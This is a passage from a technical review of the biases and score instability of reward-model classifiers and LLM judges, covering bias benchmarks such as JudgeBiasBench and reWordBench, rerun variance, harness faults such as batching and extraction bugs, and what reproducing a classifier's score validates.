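Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models used as judges are more robust than specialised ones. The results for the four large general-purpose judges support this, but size may explain much of their advantage. The seven classifiers, all with about 8 billion parameters, average 20.2%, slightly better than the two prompted judges of similar size. The two Skywork V2 classifiers are about as robust as the large judges.

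The way the test was built may also favour large prompted judges. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the two answers again, and the team kept a pair only if Gemini still preferred the chosen one. This filter was meant to remove pairs whose true order had changed, and it cut the items for the nine shared biases from 4,500 to 3,004. But it also removed any pair on which the cue had misled Gemini. Judges with similar weaknesses would therefore seem more robust than they are.

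Trained judges did worst by a wide margin. Three of the four are early models, so the result may not hold for newer ones. JudgeLM got 53.4% of the original pairs right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its changed verdicts probably had little to do with the cue.

#### Gender and race cues

According to Zhou and colleagues, classifiers are particularly vulnerable to gender and race cues. Classifiers' average sensitivity rates are 25.9% for gender and 31.5% for race, compared with 18.4% and 23.9% for judges. Ai2's three classifiers account for most of the gender gap and all of the race gap. The other four average 20.0% for gender, slightly above the judges, and 20.9% for race, slightly below them. All seven classifiers produce their scores in the same way, so training is a much more likely cause of the difference than the form of the score.

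The test also doesn't show how much of the effect is prejudice, because it has no neutral statement for comparison. "I am black" is an odd way for an AI system to begin an explanation of decimals, and a reward model might give a lower score to any response with an irrelevant opening.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) included such a control in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a study of other models. They added a note to the prompt identifying one of the two assistants as a member of one of six groups that face discrimination. In the control, the note described the assistant as a software engineer. The identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one, which shows why the missing control matters. The study doesn't settle the question for JudgeBiasBench, because it included no classifiers and its notes were outside the answers.

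#### Changes in the other direction

The sensitivity rate does not count wrong verdicts that become right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B lost 288 correct verdicts after the changes but gained 243, a net loss of 1.5 points of accuracy. For this classifier, the rewriting mostly changed which difficult pairs it judged correctly. Ai2's classifier based on the plain Llama 3.1 8B model lost 639 and gained 182, a net loss of 15.2 points, which is much clearer evidence of bias. The net loss may underestimate the bias, though, because Gemini's check kept pairs whose altered versions were relatively easy.

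Accuracy on the original pairs doesn't predict these differences well. Ai2's classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Skywork's V2 classifier were almost equally accurate, at 83.1% and 83.0%, but their sensitivity rates were 23.3% and 11.4%.

#### Retraining against the biases

Zhou and colleagues also trained both types on examples with misleading cues. Adding these examples to the training of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B lowered its sensitivity rate from 20.7% to 10.8%. For a classifier on the same base, the rate fell from 33.3% to 12.2%. The team also changed the classifier's loss function, but the new examples alone lowered the rate to 14.4%. Training data affects these biases too strongly for them to be a fixed consequence of either design.

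However, some of the improvement may be overcorrection. After retraining, the classifier was right on 80.5% of the altered pairs and 75.5% of the original ones. For the seven style biases, the cue always appears in a rejected answer, both in the new training examples and in the test. The classifier could have learned to treat confident wording or a reference as a sign of a bad answer, which would raise its accuracy on this test but lower it when a good answer contains a reference. Gemini's check alone can't explain why the retrained classifier did better on altered pairs than on original ones, because the classifier trained without the new examples was right on 56.9% of altered pairs and 77.0% of original ones.

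### The effect of placing a cue on the better answer

Lukassen and colleagues tested for this problem by adding some cues to either answer. They ran bias tests from CALM, an earlier benchmark for judges, on seven judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without writing text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this output. Like classifiers, they output numbers, but in these tests they receive both answers together, as a judge does in selection mode.

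Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. These models are evidently biased against answers with such citations. If a benchmark put citations only on worse answers, this bias would be mistaken for good judgment.

The measure of bias is excess changes, the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change when the same prompt runs twice. Swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the five judges from 2026. Strong position bias is therefore no longer typical of leading judges, and a classifier that scores answers one at a time cannot have it.

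All eight decision models had position bias, although they output numbers. Two of them derive from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% and 27% for the two decision models. Fine-tuning, the lack of a written explanation or the different form of the request could explain the increase, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

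Emotional language is still a problem for current judges. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 judges showed a similar bias. Tone may not be the only cause. Both answers in these pairs are correct and the better one is just clearer, so rewriting it to sound emotional may also make it less clear. People would have to compare the rewritten answers to find out how many of the changed verdicts are mistakes.

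#### Shifts that leave the verdict unchanged

A cue can move a score without changing which answer wins. This happened on 19 to 24% of prompts for four of the cues, including position and emotional tone: a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10, but its verdict stayed the same. Close decisions changed most often. Across all but two of the tests, 30% of verdicts changed when the original probability was below 0.6, compared with 3% when it was above 0.9.

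Classifiers show the same effect in their margins. In JudgeBiasBench, the average margin of the older Skywork classifier fell from 8.23 to 5.76 when the cues were present, and the margins of the other six classifiers also fell. RLHF uses the score itself, so an answer with a favoured feature can earn extra reward even if the feature never changes which answer wins a benchmark comparison. If a judge writes only the letter of the better answer, its output doesn't reveal such a shift.

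### Reworded benchmark items

Cues such as false citations are designed to mislead. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, instead made changes that should leave the order of the answers alone. They applied 28 kinds of change to items from the original RewardBench, in three groups:

- Changes from fixed templates, such as extra quotation marks around the text or spaces around punctuation.
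- Changes that resemble ordinary variation and noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and repeated translation into Spanish and back.
- Changes for particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program.

The team tested seven leading classifiers and three trained judges. The team reports that accuracy fell substantially, and by similar amounts for both types and for small and large models. Some changes to the input pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate of the seven under 18 of the 28 changes.

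The team compared the probabilities that each judge gave to the labels A and B, so invalid outputs couldn't occur. The similar drops therefore reflect only the models' preferences and leave out unreadable verdicts, a type of failure that only judges have. One of the three judges, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, had often failed in this way on long answers.

The most revealing change was to the format of mathematics solutions. In RewardBench, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one gives it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. Correct solutions scored lower and incorrect ones higher, as would happen if the reward models had learned to favour the box. Such a preference could also help explain why ArmoRM did so much better on RewardBench's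 Reasoning section than on RM-Bench.

Some of the other changes test reading ability more than bias. One encodes the prompt with a cipher that shifts each letter two places along the alphabet, and a reward model that can't decode it can't identify which answer fits. Random word deletion may alter the meaning, and a paraphrase may remove the flaw that made the rejected answer worse. The average drop therefore depends on which changes it includes.

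Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to be less sensitive to wording. For an answer y with a target score s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimised

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term keeps the score close to the target. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, weighted by α, which the team set to 10. The table compares this classifier with a standard one across all the changes.

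| RewardBench section | Standard: original accuracy | Standard: drop | With paraphrases: original accuracy | With paraphrases: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 15.3 | 90.5% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 16.6 | 66.4% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 9.2 | 78.9% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 20.7 | 84.9% | 15.8 |

The second classifier was less accurate than the standard one on the original items, so a smaller drop alone doesn't make it better. But on altered items it was 3 to 4 points more accurate in every section except Safety. Training on paraphrases also reduced the drops from typing errors, templates and other changes that weren't in its training data. As in the bias tests, much of the weakness came from training, and different training reduced it.

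The training also helped outside the benchmark. A prompted judge preferred the second classifier's results in up to 59% of comparisons, which covered best-of-N sampling with 64 answers per prompt and further training on the selected answers.

### Preference for related text

Judges tend to prefer their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024), cited by Malik and colleagues, found that language models recognise and favour their own output. A classifier doesn't write anything, so it has no output of its own to favour. But it derives from a model that writes, and Malik and colleagues tested whether it favours that model's text.

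They had eight models answer 977 prompts and scored the answers with classifiers based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Different classifiers use different scales, so the team converted the scores to ranks for each prompt, then compared the ranks that different groups of classifiers gave to the same answers.

This comparison removes the effect of answer quality. Suppose Llama-based classifiers give Qwen's answers an average rank of 4, with 1 as the best, and Qwen-based classifiers give the same answers an average rank of 3. Because both groups ranked the same text, the difference of one rank must come from the classifiers.

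The team found a slight but statistically significant preference of this kind in all three groups. Training data contributed to it, as classifiers trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more than classifiers trained on Skywork's data did. The preference for the base model remained when the team compared only classifiers with the same training data.

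Lukassen and colleagues left out CALM's test for self-preference because decision models don't write answers. Yet five of their eight decision models derive from Qwen models and might favour Qwen's text, as Qwen-based classifiers do.

A preference for text from related models can distort a benchmark whose chosen answers come mainly from one model family. RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by using answers from 20 models. In its precise instruction-following section, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a general preference for that model's style should largely cancel out. It doesn't cancel out when developers filter data collected from several models, so a Qwen-based classifier could select slightly too many of Qwen's answers.

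### Failures by type

The table combines these results with the failures in earlier comparisons. "Form" covers how a reward model receives the answers and outputs its verdict, and "training" includes what it inherits from its base model.

| Occurs in | Failure | Form or training? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges only, selection mode | The verdict depends on the order of the answers | Form makes it possible, and training determines how strong it is |
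| Judges only, selection mode | The verdict follows a claim that most people prefer a particular answer | Form makes it possible, because the claim refers to an answer by its label; training determines how strong it is |
| Judges only | The program can't find a verdict | Form, because the verdict is text; training on a single format makes it more common |
| Judges only, rating mode | Different answers often get the same rating | Mainly form, because the scale has few steps |
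| GPT-4o, the one judge tested | Accuracy falls as answers get longer | Unclear; both the amount of text in the prompt and the length of training examples may matter |
| Skywork, the one classifier tested | Errors far from the end are harder to detect | Probably training, though reading the score from the final token may contribute |
| Both, with the highest rates in Ai2's classifiers | A statement of gender or race lowers an answer's standing | Training, because classifiers of the same form differ widely |
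| Both | Length, formatting or tone outweighs quality | Training |
| Both | Rewording or a new answer format changes the ranking | Mainly training |
| Both | Text from the model itself or its base model gets an advantage | Training, including the base model's |

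## What reruns show about the stability of scores

A reward model can get a different score when it is run again on the same items. Classifiers vary because of software faults and rounding. Judges can vary for the same reasons, but they also generate text partly at random, and companies replace the hosted models behind them.

### A score that changed with the batch size

After releasing RewardBench in March 2024, its maintainers added a command-line tool that measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels in any preference dataset. According to the Interconnects case study, a user soon reported that a model's accuracy changed with the batch size, the number of texts the program processes at once, which should affect only speed. The model was the Beaver cost model, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, tested on 985 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Its accuracy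 was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is about 50 correct answers.

The maintainers traced most of the problems to model files and to Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most open classifiers use. The clearest fault involved DeBERTa, an older language model from Microsoft. The maintainers put the same text into one batch five times and got scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. The library handled batches incorrectly for this model without giving a warning. A model from another family gave five identical scores on the same test.

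Truncation caused a different problem. With a classifier based on Mistral 7B, the tokenizer cut off the ends of two texts in a batch of five because they exceeded the length limit. It didn't restore the end-of-sequence token, although the setting for adding it was on, so the linear layer used the wrong token's representation for those two texts.

Padding can have the same effect. All texts in a batch must have the same length, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding comes before the text, the text always ends at the last position. If it comes after, the library has to find where the text ends, and many models use the same token for padding and for the end of a text. If the library gets the end wrong, it takes the score from the wrong position. The amount of padding depends on which texts share a batch, so this error can make a score depend on the batch size.

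The maintainers turned off truncation, moved the padding to the front and ran more tests. The table shows accuracy in percent. The strong classifier in the last row appears to be one of the Starling models.

| Classifier and settings | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, wrong chat template, before the changes | 43.1 | 47.7 | Not reported | −0.09 |
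| Beaver, wrong chat template, after the changes | 46.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 | −0.09 |
| Beaver, correct chat template, after the changes | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.1 | −0.16 |
| An older OpenAssistant model | 59.0 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 0.82 |
| A strong classifier, probably Starling | 76.4 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 2.64 |

In the first row, the larger batch added 45 correct pairs, which is unlikely to be random noise. Even two separate rounds of coin flips on all 985 pairs would typically differ by only about 22. The average margin hardly changed.

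Exact ties between chosen and rejected scores would explain both facts. If truncation cut off a long prompt before the answers began, the chosen and rejected texts would become identical. At batch size 1 they would get the same score, which counts as a miss if the code requires the chosen answer to score higher. In larger batches, small numerical differences would break these ties, about half of them in favour of the chosen answer. This would also explain why accuracy at batch size 1 rose to 46.6% after the maintainers turned truncation off. The case study doesn't test this explanation.

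The user had also run Beaver without its proper chat template. Across the batch sizes tested after the changes, the number of correct pairs varied by 14 with the wrong template and by 9 with the correct one. This fits the maintainers' view that wrong templates add variation, although the difference is small.

Some developers had also configured their classifiers with the wrong number of outputs. The library's standard class sorts texts into categories and outputs one number for each, but a reward model normally needs only one. If there are two, the harness may use the wrong one and produce the same wrong score every time, so a rerun wouldn't reveal the fault. Some classifiers have several outputs by design, because they rate several attributes of an answer.

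### Rounding and close pairs

Some variation remains even if the code is correct. Many classifiers run in 16-bit precision, which stores only about three significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In this format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The maintainers found that 32-bit precision reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

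They concluded that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. After their changes, each classifier's highest and lowest accuracy differed by 0.9 to 1.4 points, so the lower end of that estimate seems more realistic for a well-configured model. Even a 1-point error is twice the lead of the top model in the June 2025 RewardBench 2 table.

Rounding errors matter most when the scores of two answers are close. Suppose they add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each score. The noise in the margin then has a standard deviation of s√2, and the probability that it reverses a verdict with margin m is

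$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.1, noise would reverse a verdict about 36% of the time if the margin were 0.05, but only about 0.02% of the time if it were 0.5.

The maintainers' results don't clearly support their expectation that better reward models would have larger margins and therefore be less sensitive to noise. The strong classifier's average margin was three times OpenAssistant's, yet its number of correct pairs changed by 11 between batch sizes 1 and 20, compared with 10 for OpenAssistant. Sensitivity to noise depends on how many pairs have margins near zero, and a classifier with a large average margin can still have many of those.

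Tests of typed decision models, which output a probability for each option, suggest that numerical outputs can be very stable. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice to eight of these models. On pairs from preference datasets, six models gave the same verdict both times on more than 99.7% of pairs, while Solar Decide changed about one verdict in ten. Solar Decide's probabilities moved by about 0.10 on average between identical requests, compared with 0.003 for a typical model.

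### The same judge with the same prompt

Much of the variation between a judge's reruns comes from sampling, so it depends heavily on temperature. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from that pair's majority verdict. At a temperature of 0, the average was 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

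The chance that two runs disagree is higher than these percentages. If a judge picks answer A in 86% of runs and B in 14%, that chance is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. The average chance for the pairs in this study must be between about 14% and 24%, because some pairs were much less stable than others. For each judge, at least half the pairs had minority verdicts in 6% of runs or fewer, but eight of the 29 had them in more than 20%.

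The study probably overstates how much verdicts vary in ordinary benchmark use, because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so position bias added to the variation. A judge that always picked the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly, even at a temperature of 0. Position bias may be why one pair still had 50% minority verdicts at that temperature.

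Other results at a temperature of 0 show higher stability. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times with each of three prompts, and agreement between runs was always at least 95.54%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reran 16 judges three to five times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

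*Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less agreement on MT-Bench. The most consistent of its judges, Qwen 3, scored 0.563 on this kind of scale and gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. Differences in models, prompts and temperature could all contribute to the gap. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0 but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

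Newer models still change some verdicts when rerun. When Lukassen and colleagues sent identical prompts more than once to five judges from 2026, the share of changed verdicts on the preference pairs ranged from about 2% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. On questions with definite answers, none of the five changed more than 3% of its verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. One version changed 5.16% of its verdicts between runs, and the other changed 14.71%.

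When a judge is rerun, some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes partly cancel in the overall score. The standard error formula for comparing two models also applies to two runs of one judge. Because the expected difference between the runs is zero, it reduces to √(f/n), where f is the share of the n items on which the runs disagree. For the 1,763 RewardBench 2 items outside the Ties domain, the standard error is about 0.5 points if 5% of results change and 0.9 points if 15% change. A judge can therefore be unreliable on individual items and still have a fairly stable overall score. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar pattern when it ran GPT-4o mini ten times as a judge. Average scores were stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between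 adjacent models in the ranking.

A highly consistent judge can still judge poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the more consistent of two small judges agreed less with human ratings.

### Swapped answers and reworded instructions

Position bias can go unnoticed if every rerun presents the answers in the same order. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency of the judges that Norman and colleagues reran, at 0.992 on MT-Bench. But when they presented each pair in both orders, it picked the answer in the same position about 69% of the time.

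Across the 16 judges, swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. GPT-4o mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% and 25.3%. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

These percentages include verdicts that would have changed on an ordinary rerun, so they aren't directly comparable with Lukassen and colleagues' figures for position bias beyond chance. Norman and colleagues also turned reasoning off for several models, which may have made them more sensitive to order.

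Rewording the instructions can also change verdicts. Yagubyan tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten of the pairs, running each judge 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the majority verdict on a close pair can differ between two sets of 20 runs even with the same prompt.

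Changing only the layout of a request can change the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues gave the typed decision models the same text in three formats, one of which asked about each criterion separately. Switching from the standard format to another changed about 5% of verdicts on average, although most of these models almost always repeated their verdicts when the request stayed the same.

### Later versions of hosted models

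A rerun under the same commercial model name may use a different model, because a harness can store the prompt but not the model. Customers can avoid this if the provider offers a dated version that they can continue to request. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered dated versions of the models the study used in April and May 2026, while Anthropic and Google did not.

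Updating a judge model can make it stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that grade essays and found a significant change in severity in all five comparisons. The direction of the change varied, even within one model family, so a fixed correction wouldn't work.

Scores can change greatly when the model version changes. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 rated about two dozen research papers. With one set of instructions, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions or the software that sent them moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two models stayed between 43 and 79 points.

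A uniform change in severity would matter less in a reward-model benchmark, because it largely cancels when the harness compares answers to the same prompt. But rankings can also change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* used both versions of Claude Sonnet to rank the same models, and about five of the 45 pairs changed order.

Some of the changes in ranking seen after a judge model is updated would occur without the update. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had two dated versions of an OpenAI model score 220 items and ran the newer one twice. Of the 66 items in the top 30%, 18 (27.3%) changed between versions and 12 (18.2%) changed between the two runs of the newer version. A study that ran each version only once could have attributed all 18 changes to the update.

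### An accidental rerun in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 contains something close to a rerun of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Malik and colleagues used Claude to filter the Factuality items, keeping only the 475 it got right. Its published score on those items is 73.3%, equivalent to getting about 127 of them wrong. The paper doesn't compare the two results or explain the difference, so any explanation is an inference.

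Sampling may explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it. The filter removed about 30% of the items, so the 475 that remained came from about 680. If the benchmark had simply repeated the filter on all 680, about as many verdicts should have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, because two identical runs are interchangeable. A loss of 127 would then imply at least 254 changed verdicts, or 37% of the 680. Recent commercial judges changed only about 2 to 15% of their verdicts in the reruns of pairs described above. Verdicts can change more often when a judge chooses among four answers instead of two, but probably not often enough to reach 37%.

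The mode probably changed as well. The filter used selection mode, but Claude's Math score of 75.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 183 items. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this suggests partial credit for ties in rating mode. Ties could explain some of the loss in Factuality too. Each two-way tie loses half a point, so 254 of them would lower the score to 73.3% even if Claude never rated a wrong answer above the one labelled correct. There were probably fewer ties than that, with Claude rating some wrong answers higher.

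The instructions are another likely cause, because the filter asked only about accuracy, while general judging instructions usually ask about overall quality.

Rerunning the same items with three prompts could separate these causes. Repeating the filter prompt unchanged would show the effect of sampling. Asking about overall quality instead of accuracy, still in selection mode, would show the effect of the instructions, and asking for separate accuracy ratings would show the effect of the mode. Each prompt would need several runs, because the effect of the prompt can't be separated from sampling variation in a single run.

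Sampling also affects which items are in the benchmark. If an identical rerun of the filter changed 10% of Claude's verdicts, about 34 of the 475 items would drop out and a similar number of discarded items would qualify. The labels on the items wouldn't change.

### Which variation can be removed

| Cause | Affects | Can better code remove it? | Can averaging over runs remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
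| Faulty batching, lost end tokens or wrong padding | Mainly classifiers | Yes | No, because every run has the same fault |
| Wrong chat template | Both | Yes | No |
| Wrong number of outputs | Classifiers | Yes, if the developer documents the correct output | No |
| Rounding | Both | Partly, with higher precision | Partly, if the runs use different batches |
| Sampling | Judges | Mostly, with a temperature of 0 | Yes |
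| Order of answers | Judges in selection mode | No | Yes, if the runs balance the positions |
| Wording of the instructions | Judges | No | Only across the wordings tested |
| New version of a hosted model | Commercial judges | No | No |

A developer can make a classifier's score easier to repeat by fixing the batch size, the software versions and the hardware, but this doesn't make the score more accurate. With a batch size of 1, Beaver might have scored 43.1% every time, although that score was apparently wrong because of truncation. Changing the batch size is therefore a useful test, because a large change in accuracy points to a fault.

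A temperature of 0 has a similar limitation for judges. It selects the most probable token at each step, which produces a single line of reasoning. The resulting verdict may differ from the one the judge would reach most often over many samples. Majority voting estimates that most frequent verdict directly.

Majority voting takes few runs to find a judge's usual verdict on clear items and many runs on close ones. If a judge picks the same answer in 90% of runs, a majority of three votes matches its usual verdict about 97% of the time, and a majority of 11 almost always does. If it picks the same answer in 55% of runs, a majority of three matches 57% of the time and a majority of 11 matches 63% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took a majority of 11 runs to reach 95%. Adding runs only for the close items would therefore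 be a better use of money than running the whole benchmark 11 times.

Once a provider withdraws a model, developers can't rerun it, even with better code or more votes. Open weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. For commercial judges, developers can at least detect some updates by regularly sending a few fixed prompts at a temperature of 0 and checking whether the responses change. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that such prompts revealed within hours that a provider had restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4.

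## What reproducing classifier scores validates in a prompt-based evaluation

A team can check a new harness by rerunning models with published scores. Classifiers are the easiest to rerun, so the team may test only those before using the harness to publish scores for judges. Matching classifier scores are good evidence that the data, labels and averaging used for both types are correct, but they provide almost no evidence about the prompts, generated text and extraction code used only for judges.

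### The case for checking with a classifier

A classifier with public weights makes a good test case because everyone can run exactly the same model, and no provider can change it between the original run and the rerun. It also needs no judging instructions. Malik and colleagues report that even an average 70-billion-parameter model finishes RewardBench 2 in about 30 minutes, so a team can repeat the check after every code change.

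The scores also barely change between runs. Malik and colleagues list RewardBench 2 scores for the same 17 classifiers in two tables, presumably from separate runs. The scores differ by 0.16 points on average and 0.6 at most, both below the 1 to 3% error that Interconnects called unavoidable after the batch-size case.

Classifier scores have so little noise that they can reveal small faults in the data and labels. Suppose a harness swaps the chosen and rejected answers in 5% of pairs. A classifier that should score 90% would get 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%, and rounding can't explain a four-point drop.

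Comparing reproduced scores with published ones also reveals mistakes in weighting. Ai2's instructions for the first RewardBench include subset scores for the Beaver cost model. In Safety, Beaver scores between 82% and 100% on four subsets but only 28.4% on the fifth, which contains 250 of the section's 740 prompts. Ai2 weights the subsets by number of prompts, which gives a section score of 72.2%. Weighting them equally would give 81.6%. In Reasoning, Ai2 gives mathematics and code equal weight, which lowers Beaver's score from 53.1% to 46.7%.

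Reruns can also help settle disagreements between published scores. Huang and colleagues list a RewardBench 2 score of 74.5 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, while Malik and colleagues give 84.1. For the 3-billion-parameter model in the same series, the two papers' scores differ by only 0.2 points. The 9.6-point gap could come from a copying error or a fault in one team's setup. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor could rerun the evaluation in a few minutes to see which score it supports.

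### What a matching score doesn't test

A match can't show that the labels are correct, because the original run and the rerun use the same ones. It also provides no direct evidence about the components that only judges use, such as the instruction template, the order of the answers and the rule for invalid outputs. Let F be the event that one of these components is faulty, and M the event that the classifier's score matches. The classifier's run never uses the faulty component, so a match is equally likely with or without the fault:

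$$P(M \mid F) = P(M \mid \text{not } F)$$

By Bayes' theorem, P(F | M) then equals P(F). If the chance of a fault in the judge's code was 20% before the check, it is still 20% afterwards.

This calculation assumes that faults in the two paths are independent, which is probably too strict, because a team whose classifier code works may be more careful in general. Suppose half of all teams are careful. Careful teams reproduce the classifier's score 95% of the time and have a fault in their judge code 5% of the time, compared with 60% and 35% for the other teams. Reproducing the score then raises the chance that a team is careful from 50% to 61%, and lowers the chance of a fault in its judge code from 20% to about 17%. A match is therefore some evidence that the judge code works, but running a judge would provide far more.

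The two paths may also share less code than they seem to. Ai2's repository has common code for formatting datasets, but it runs classifiers and judges from separate scripts. If a harness loads data or averages results separately in each script, a fault in the judge's version won't affect the classifier's scores. A developer can count a component as tested only after confirming that both scripts call the same functions for it.

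### Faults that change only the judge's score

Suppose a judge is right on 85% of answer pairs and a classifier is right on 80%. The table shows the scores a harness would report for them under different conditions.

| Condition | Judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code and no invalid outputs | 85% | 80% |
| 20% invalid outputs, counted as wrong | 68% | 80% |
| 20% invalid outputs, counted as half right | 78% | 80% |
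| 20% invalid outputs, dropped | 85% | 80% |
| Random order, never mapped back to the original answers | 50% | 80% |
| Chosen answer always first | 95% | 80% |

In the rows with invalid outputs, the judge is assumed to be still right on 85% of the items for which the program finds a verdict, so it gets 0.8 × 85% = 68% of all items right. Giving half credit for the other 20% adds 10 points, for a score of 78%, and dropping those items gives a score of 85%. If each item had four answers, the credit for a random guess would be a quarter, and the score would be 73%.

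Each of these rules is defensible, but the accuracies they produce differ by up to 17 points, enough to change whether the judge ranks above the classifier. Dropping invalid outputs is the most generous rule if the judge tends to give no verdict on hard items. For example, if it would have been right on only 60% of the items without a verdict, its accuracy on the full set would be 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%.

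The judge scores 50% when the harness shuffles the answers but always counts A as correct. The chosen answer is A in half of the pairs, and the judge correctly picks A in 85% of those. In the other half, the judge picks A only when it is wrong, which happens 15% of the time. The average is 50%, as it would be for any other judge.

A developer would probably notice if every judge scored 50%, but this fault is easier to miss when it affects only some items. Suppose the harness reshuffles the answers when it retries an invalid output but keeps the old record of which answer was A. If 10% of the items need a retry, a judge that would otherwise score 85% scores 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%, which looks like an ordinary result.

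The judge in the last row has position bias. It is right 95% of the time when the chosen answer comes first and 75% when it comes second. It would score 85% with balanced positions, but it scores 95% in a harness that always puts the chosen answer first. In that harness, it would rank above a better judge that was right 90% of the time in both positions.

#### A real extraction fault

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users challenge their answers, reports a fault of this kind. A judge labelled each answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR, and the extraction program first checked whether the judge's text contained "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT.

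The first run produced 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED and none of the other two verdicts. It gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters an initial accuracy of 100% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The researchers knew this could not be right because they had already read transcripts with wrong answers. They had saved the transcripts separately from the verdicts, so they could regrade them within minutes instead of spending several hours regenerating them.

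This fault was easy to spot because it removed a whole category of verdicts. If the judge had written "INCORRECT" in only a few responses and "WRONG" in the rest, the program might have misread only those few and produced a believable score. Rerunning a classifier would not have revealed the fault in either case, because classifiers don't output words.

### Whether RewardBench 2's downstream tests included judges

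The same gap can affect evidence about what a benchmark score predicts. The evidence linking RewardBench 2 scores to downstream use comes from experiments with 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling (the correlation of 0.87) and 17 in reinforcement learning. The benchmark also ranks judges, and this evidence may not apply to them if the experiments included none.

The reinforcement-learning runs included no generative judges, since all 17 reward models were the team's own classifiers. The team also used only these 17 models to compare RewardBench 2 with other benchmarks. The resulting correlations, such as 0.97 with the first RewardBench and 0.96 with RM-Bench, therefore don't show that the benchmarks rank judges similarly.

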